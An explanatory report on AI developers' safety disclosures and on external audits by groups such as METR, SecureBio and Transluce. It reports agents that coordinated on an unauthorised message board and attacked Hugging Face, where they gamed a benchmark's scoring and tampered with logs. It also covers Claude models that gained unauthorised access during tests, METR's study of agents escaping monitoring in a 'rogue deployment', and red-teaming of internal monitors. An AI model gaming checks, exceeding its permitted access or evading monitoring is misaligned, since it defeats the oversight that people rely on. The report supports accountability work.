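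In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring evaluation awareness but complains that it gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The size of the effect could matter a lot. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which the model did not act on a suspicion that it was being tested. The rate within that group would be 3.5%, which might better predict the model's behaviour with real users. If awareness made no difference, 2% would be the better forecast.

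OpenAI's summary of its results for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September, is vaguer. OpenAI says Astra "responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol" to difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red-teamers. That would be true whether unsafe responses fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. OpenAI refers readers to the full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a separate section on these prompts and also covers alignment tests by the UK's AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

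OpenAI revised that card six days after publishing it, clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because developers may train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests that already exist. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It deserves some credit for recording the changes in a public log, but anyone who relied on the card before the revision did so without this information.

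SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness from discovery to retest. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, tested versions of the OpenAI model with different safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate programs that screen biological requests, so the model had to refuse by itself. It rarely did when SecureBio asked for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request. All the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

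OpenAI and SecureBio both had some time to act on the findings. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and sent its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI launched the model on Tuesday 17 November. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. The summary used the word "rarely" instead of a rate, and the figures were in a separate technical report.

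Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro shows how much the choice of what to test can depend on judgements made before testing begins. To decide which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to focus on, Google DeepMind looked for situations in which the model could give attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. It drew on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own specialists. Google sensibly warns that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce, and it uses them mainly to set priorities. An outsider could read the same literature but could not repeat the internal judgements, and a scenario that Google ranked low might receive little testing.

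The differences between companies used to be larger, and may still be among developers that publish less. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what seven developers had reported by July 2025. It found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, with numerical results and comparisons with people and other models. It judged Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro moderately detailed, and found no reported tests of this kind for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the missing tests, but DeepSeek cannot withdraw those copies if the results are bad.

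### Internal audit and review

Developers publish much less about internal audits of whether they kept to their own rules than about the tests themselves.

Anthropic's August report describes the review a model must go through before staff can use it, and recent changes to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. It also includes Claude's assessment of the report. Anthropic trained Claude, so its approval cannot count as independent, though an AI model may well spot gaps in a long argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

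Anthropic has published an example of an internal check failing. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a fault in the test set-up left them online. Anthropic had found the incidents by using an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts. It reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

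Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company published the error and the numbers, so readers can see how far the first search fell short. The episode suggests that outside scrutiny can improve an internal review before the outsider has read anything, since preparing the files for METR exposed the gap.

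### Late and missing reports

In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published the card. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert criticised the eventual card as meagre and worrying. Other experts made similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4.

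OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This is a problem because the company was deciding for itself which models needed a report, and a less advanced model can still have millions of users. One critic also raised concerns in Fortune about models that developers adapt for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, because these can behave very differently from the originals.

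xAI, the developer of Grok, launched Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date of its last update, 20 August. In it the company divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and describes its approach to both as a combination of testing and safeguards. A buyer who adopted the model at launch could not have relied on the August version.

The largest developers have since become more prompt. OpenAI dated its GPT-6.2 card to launch day, and Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 within two days of that model's release. OpenAI has also begun to cover variants. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gives results for GPT-6.1 Terra on attacks, mental health and deception. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published four days later, covers a model specialised in the life sciences and includes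 its own biological risk tests. These addenda partly answer the criticism about adapted models. Companies also have less freedom to publish late or not at all now that California and the European Union regulate their reporting.

### How many claims can outsiders verify?

These examples come from a few companies and may not be typical. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined a broader sample of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It assessed whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it, and scored the claims on six points related to reproducibility. It found that about 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

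The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. OpenAI's statement that Astra responds "more safely" is ambiguous if read without the full card. A report that gave a percentage without describing the prompts or stating the number of attempts would be incomplete. The public cannot repeat SecureBio's tests of versions without safeguards because it cannot use those versions. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures.

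The 21% is a rough figure. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The interval would be wider if claims from the same document succeed or fail together, as they probably do. The result also depends on which claims the researcher picks, because a document that makes one vague promise and reports 20 reproducible benchmark scores could look good or bad.

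A claim can also fail Chaudhury's test for a good reason. Developers should not publish every prompt from a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and outsiders can't repeat that test without the prompts. STREAM allows for details that only an independent body has seen, but Chaudhury's test relies on public information alone, so it measures what the public can check. A claim can pass without being important, since an exact score on a trivial public test is easy to verify but may show nothing about how dangerous a model is.

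### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Among other things, they promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models and to report publicly on the results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence, using an AI search tool to supplement their reading, and gave a point for each indicator that the evidence satisfied.

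The companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed the commitments only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The 17% reflects secrecy and commitments that did not fit the company, as well as weak security. Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might sensibly keep quiet about how it protects its models from theft. Some signatories also do little model development of their own, so a promise about model weights may hardly apply to them.

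High scores also need careful interpretation. One indicator covers external red teaming, another covers support for initiatives that help citizens understand AI, and each is worth one point. A company that ran a brief, shallow red-team exercise could earn the same point as one that gave experts six months, if its public evidence met the criterion. The study also cannot show whether companies changed their conduct because of the commitments or were already doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

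Their method follows the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also used yes-or-no indicators to score developers on disclosure. Any index of this kind has to give developers credit for disclosing bad results. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Opus 5.5 that, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic should get credit for that disclosure, but someone who used the index to choose the safest model would then be counting a poor refusal rate in the model's favour.

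### Grading the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the promises 12 companies make in their safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing commitment on every criterion.

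| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The best existing commitments would add up to 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor has already made each of them, which weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, though it doesn't show that a single company could easily make them all.

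Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable definitions. Most left important steps to be decided later, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company promises only to consider a pause, nobody can show that it broke its promise by carrying on.

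Companies had most to learn from one another about governance. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company logs its changes and explains them, as OpenAI did when it revised its Astra card.

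The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry might do worse. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework they derived the criteria from. Another group might choose different criteria or weights. But the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies and sceptics can dispute individual scores.

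They also acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written down. A company with a strong internal audit team that its framework never mentions would score zero. Another could copy its competitors' best sentences and score three times the median without changing how it tests its models. Copying commitments without following them is riskier now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A cautious company therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague, even though a vague framework would score badly.

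## What have outside auditors of AI developers reported?

Outsiders can check few of a developer's claims from its public documents alone, but some evaluators now see much more. METR, the non-profit that reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, published a series of findings in 2026 from its work with several leading developers. Its staff tested unreleased models, read confidential documents and in some cases had nearly the same access as employees.

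### From testing a model to examining a company

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. They may get an unreleased version, or one without safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. With this access they can measure what the model can do and which requests it complies with, but they can't learn what the developer's own staff use it for or who reads the alert when an agent behaves strangely.

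Those details matter more as developers hand more of their own work to AI agents, because an agent with access to a company's computers can do harm before the company sells the model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from a test of one component. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), discusses a lapse that illustrates the problem. Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and a test of how much chemistry the model knew would not have revealed it.

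Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An evaluator on site who gets an odd answer from a model can read the logs and ask the engineer who wrote the monitoring code, whereas one working through an API can only send more prompts. The most sensitive material also never has to leave the premises.

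The same access creates problems for the developer. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their assignment, or misconduct that exposes the company to a lawsuit, and staff must spend time answering their questions. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with supervised access, limits on what evaluators take away, and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor.

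### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report no serious problems even if one checked much more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The table roughly describes each level.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader can believe |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and looks mainly at a particular system | The conclusions about that system are sound if the company's information was accurate and complete |
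| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The conclusions cover the company more broadly, but still depend on some of what it told the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | The conclusions would survive most errors and omissions by the company, though perhaps not a determined deception |
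| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out serious deception | The company has not misled the auditor in any way that would change the conclusions |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

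A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also make it easier to see when an audit is deep but narrow. An evaluator who spends weeks studying one monitoring system may understand it better than most of the company's staff, but learn nothing about how the company protects its model weights.

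Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. For example, an audit of a monitoring system might lapse when the company replaces the model that does the monitoring. Otherwise, a customer could still be relying on the outdated report a year later.

### March: one evaluator and Anthropic's monitoring

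The first embedded assessment of a leading developer was small. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, one staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. The evaluator tested whether an agent could do something harmful without those systems catching it, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

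An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise. That is to the company's credit, but the assessment happened because someone inside wanted it, and Anthropic could have declined to repeat it.

After that result, it was no longer reasonable to assume that the monitoring was complete. But the exercise involved one person working for three weeks on a subset of the systems, so it could not establish how many weaknesses remained. It also did not measure how likely Anthropic's models were to exploit them, which matters because a monitor with several weaknesses may be adequate for a model that never tries to evade it.

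METR repeated the exercise at OpenAI later in the year, this time with two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They also spent three weeks and found several new weaknesses. Two companies are too few to generalise from, but at both, a very small team found problems the company's own engineers had missed.

### February to March: four companies at once

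In a larger project, METR examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies could escape human control. Its progress report had proposed assessing each company as a whole rather than one model at a time (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

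Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, the companies' system cards and the findings of the March red-teaming at Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

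METR was looking at the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: might they attempt them?
- Opportunity: would the company's safeguards let an attempt succeed?

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make it highly robust, so a company that looked for it could probably have shut it down.

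"Plausibly" here means that METR could not rule out a rogue deployment from what the companies had shown it. METR did not report that one had happened, or give a probability that one would. Even this is a notable finding for four competitors to let an outsider publish, since none of them could have learned it about the others.

The report is much less useful for comparing the four companies. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of their capabilities or safety, and let them anonymise their non-public information. Readers therefore learn that the problem exists in the industry but not which company has it worst. Companies could also leave the project without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth took part and dropped out. METR acknowledges that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and that its need for good relations with the companies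 affected some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

METR also expected the findings to become outdated quickly. It predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### July: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

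Within four months of the assessment window, a large group of agents at one of those companies, OpenAI, did coordinate without permission. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, which should have isolated it from the internet and the other agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found and used an unauthorised shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the agents had a universal method of cheating on the benchmark within four hours. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheated answers, and some tried to tamper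 with the logs.

The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The accepted explanation, based on early accounts, had been that an agent broke in to steal the answers to its test. But the agents could already produce answers, and apparently feared that a scorer would reject any they had obtained the wrong way. The investigators also estimated that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had a task that they could not complete honestly. At least one agent saw the plan on the message board, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

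The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and ran some experiments, to find out how the agents had behaved and why. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident.

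These terms limited what the investigators could establish. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the situation with one detail changed, the most direct way to test an explanation of the agents' motives. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Agents' conduct before and after that week was mostly out of scope, so it is hard to judge whether the attack was isolated or part of a pattern.

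Three people could not read the transcripts of 1,200 agents in six days. Even if all three were on site throughout, each would have had to cover about 67 agents a day. They therefore delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI paid for the computing, which would have cost an ordinary customer about $400,000.

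The investigators caught at least one error in the AI analysts' work. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to check, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh, since other agents had approved the plan. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. They could correct the mistake only because they looked at that case themselves, and there were far too many cases to check them all.

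The report is still the best public account of the attack. Readers can give considerable weight to its description of what the agents did, because it is based on transcripts that quote the agents' reasoning at the time. The estimates of how many agents did what depend more on the AI analysts. The investigators could say little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behave this way.

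### October: agreeing with Anthropic for a different reason

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In October, METR assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

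These two judgements are compatible because a catastrophe requires a model that is both badly misaligned and able to do great damage, as well as a failure of the company's safeguards. Anthropic's eight claims address all three conditions. They include one that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, several that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and two that safeguards would probably or somewhat probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had several layers of protection, each in fair condition.

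METR's reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They were not confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

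An example with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose one analyst trusts the company's training and safeguards. She estimates a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.02%. A second analyst has little faith in the training or safeguards but thinks the model is not very capable. His estimates are 20%, 0.2% and 50%, which also give an overall risk of 0.02%.

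The two analysts agree about the current model. If the company then trains a much more capable one and both raise the middle figure to 50%, the first analyst's estimate rises to 0.1% and the second's to 5%, 50 times as high. Neither METR nor Anthropic published figures like these, and real risks do not divide so neatly. But the example shows how a reviewer can endorse a conclusion and still give readers a strong reason not to extend it to the next model.

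The August report covered models up to July, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared. If the earlier models were judged safe mainly because their capabilities were limited, safety has to be assessed again with each new release. A conclusion based on well-tested training methods or robust monitoring would have stayed valid for longer.

The review is itself seriously limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They did not interview engineers or test the monitoring for this review, so they probably would not have discovered any errors in the internal report. The review is close to the bottom of the assurance scale. It supports its criticisms better than its agreement, because a reviewer can find gaps in an argument by reading it but would have to check the underlying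 facts to confirm that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

### The same pattern with more access

METR then examined another part of the August report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage, this time with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

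The disagreement was partly about wording. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

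The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally compatible with the indicator's value of 1.97, but most readers would probably imagine something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It could make this criticism only because it had seen the private number.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was based on the same high level of access. It reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to combine it. Greater access had shifted the debate from whether Anthropic was disclosing everything relevant to how to interpret the evidence. That is progress, but the public could not follow most of the debate because Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence that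 METR found most informative.

In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) was more critical. It found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### What the developers think

The industry accepts outside assessment in principle. Charnock and colleagues observe that third-party evaluations are becoming a more important part of managing risk, citing a 2025 publication by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has also proposed reporting tiers that would let a few trusted experts see the sensitive details, which implies a similar role for outsiders.

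The companies' safety frameworks are less definite about when outside testing should happen. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's both provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could usually skip outside testing for a particular model and still argue that it had kept to such wording.

AI developers made firmer promises after the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents that summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic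 argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it will let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators with the right expertise and no equity in the company.

This is a reasonable answer to the problem of secrecy, but the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the developer. It works only if there are enough evaluators with the skill and independence to deserve that trust.

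### Can the evaluators keep up?

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that it is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

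These ties don't appear to have stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic. It has found holes in the company's monitoring, called one of the company's arguments inadequate and suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. The criticisms about staffing and authority are harder to answer. One evaluator worked on the March pilot, three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and three people are named on the October review of a section in a 186-page report.

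Funding for auditors is increasing. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. But people who understand both frontier models and auditing are scarce, and developers want to hire many of them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations pool their experts in consortia. It also calls for a scheme to accredit auditors and a body to audit them, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

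More staff would not help much if auditors lacked the methods to do the job. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Financial auditors can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk.

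Cotra and Brundage's group disagree partly about what should come first. Brundage and colleagues want trusted auditors to examine confidential evidence and give the public a verdict, with standards improving as the profession grows. Cotra worries that good standards cannot develop while the evidence stays hidden and everyone has to rely on somebody's opaque judgement. The November assessment of Anthropic supports this concern, because METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret the same data, and other scientists who might have helped could not see most of it.

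The commentary on Anthropic's August report notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would detect changes between models much sooner than occasional assessments, but it would need far more evaluators than the teams of one to three people who did most of this work in 2026.

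Outside testing can also create risks. According to Anthropic, all four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The UK's AISI has also reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. METR, which holds confidential information from several competing developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access like an employee's at several leading developers will be a more valuable target.

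## Who decides what an outside auditor may publish?

METR's staff, who were at Anthropic by invitation, saw much more of its evidence in autumn 2026 than they could show anyone else, because Anthropic decided what to redact. An evaluator that wants to work inside a company has to agree terms with it, and those terms govern what the public reads.

Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says. A company with only a right to comment can ask for changes, but the evaluator can refuse. A company with a right to redact can remove specified information but cannot rewrite the rest. A company whose approval is needed for publication can stop the whole report.

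### How a developer can shape an honest report

A developer can influence a report before anyone drafts it by choosing the auditor. This choice matters even if every candidate is honest, because a specialist in biological weapons probably won't notice that nobody reads the company's security alerts. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. It offered "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, a description that fits METR. Anthropic chose this reviewer itself, although METR was hardly a lenient choice given what it had published about Anthropic.

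A developer may also have a say over which people do the work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms for a six-week assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but Transluce would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had turned someone down for asking awkward questions.

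Even a fixed fee can make an evaluator cautious if it hopes for another contract. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An earlier headline from the same outlet, The Next Web, reported that Anthropic, by contrast, was paying its evaluator and had said that this was not how it should work.

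Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding, and critics may object to that too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

An assessor also has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day buy it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of four assessors in OpenAI's November programme, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

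The scope of an audit determines what its report can cover. METR's first task in the same programme is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it could write an excellent report on the run from which readers learn nothing about how OpenAI trained its other models.

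Developers can also define the scope by supplying the claims for evaluators to check. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. Precise claims are useful to check because evaluators can show them to be false. But an evaluator who checks only the company's claims may miss a danger the company never thought to make a claim about.

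Access limits what the evaluator can find within that scope. An evaluator can truthfully report that it found no attempts at sabotage in the logs it read, whether it read every log or a tenth of them. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to see what access it lacked.

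Redaction can weaken a finding while leaving every remaining sentence accurate. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system missed 40 of 100 dangerous actions, and the company removes the numbers as confidential. Readers would still learn that the system missed some dangerous actions, but not whether it missed 4 or 40. Even a right to read the draft first gives the company some power if it can delay publication indefinitely.

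The power to block publication distorts the public record in a way that readers of any single report cannot detect. Suppose outside teams carry out 100 assessments and 30 find serious problems. If developers block half of those 30, the public sees 85 reports, of which 15, or about 18%, describe serious problems, compared with 30% of all the assessments. Developers may not need to use the power, because an evaluator who knows about it may tone down a draft to get it approved.

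### September: two promises and a list of conditions

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to give up the strongest of these powers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" by the company. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

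A right to publish key findings might not cover the evidence behind them. An evaluator can be editorially independent, in that it writes its own conclusions, and still have to remove whatever the company calls confidential.

On 18 September, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out a more precise list. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their findings and evidence. The company could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would have a limited time to do so. With no time limit, a company could delay a report indefinitely without ever refusing permission.

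The letter also covers how a developer can influence a report at earlier stages. Its signatories oppose making payment depend on the findings. They also oppose using evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. They want companies to give several evaluation organisations access and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They want evaluators to be able to talk to employees one to one, take concerns directly to the board, and have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.

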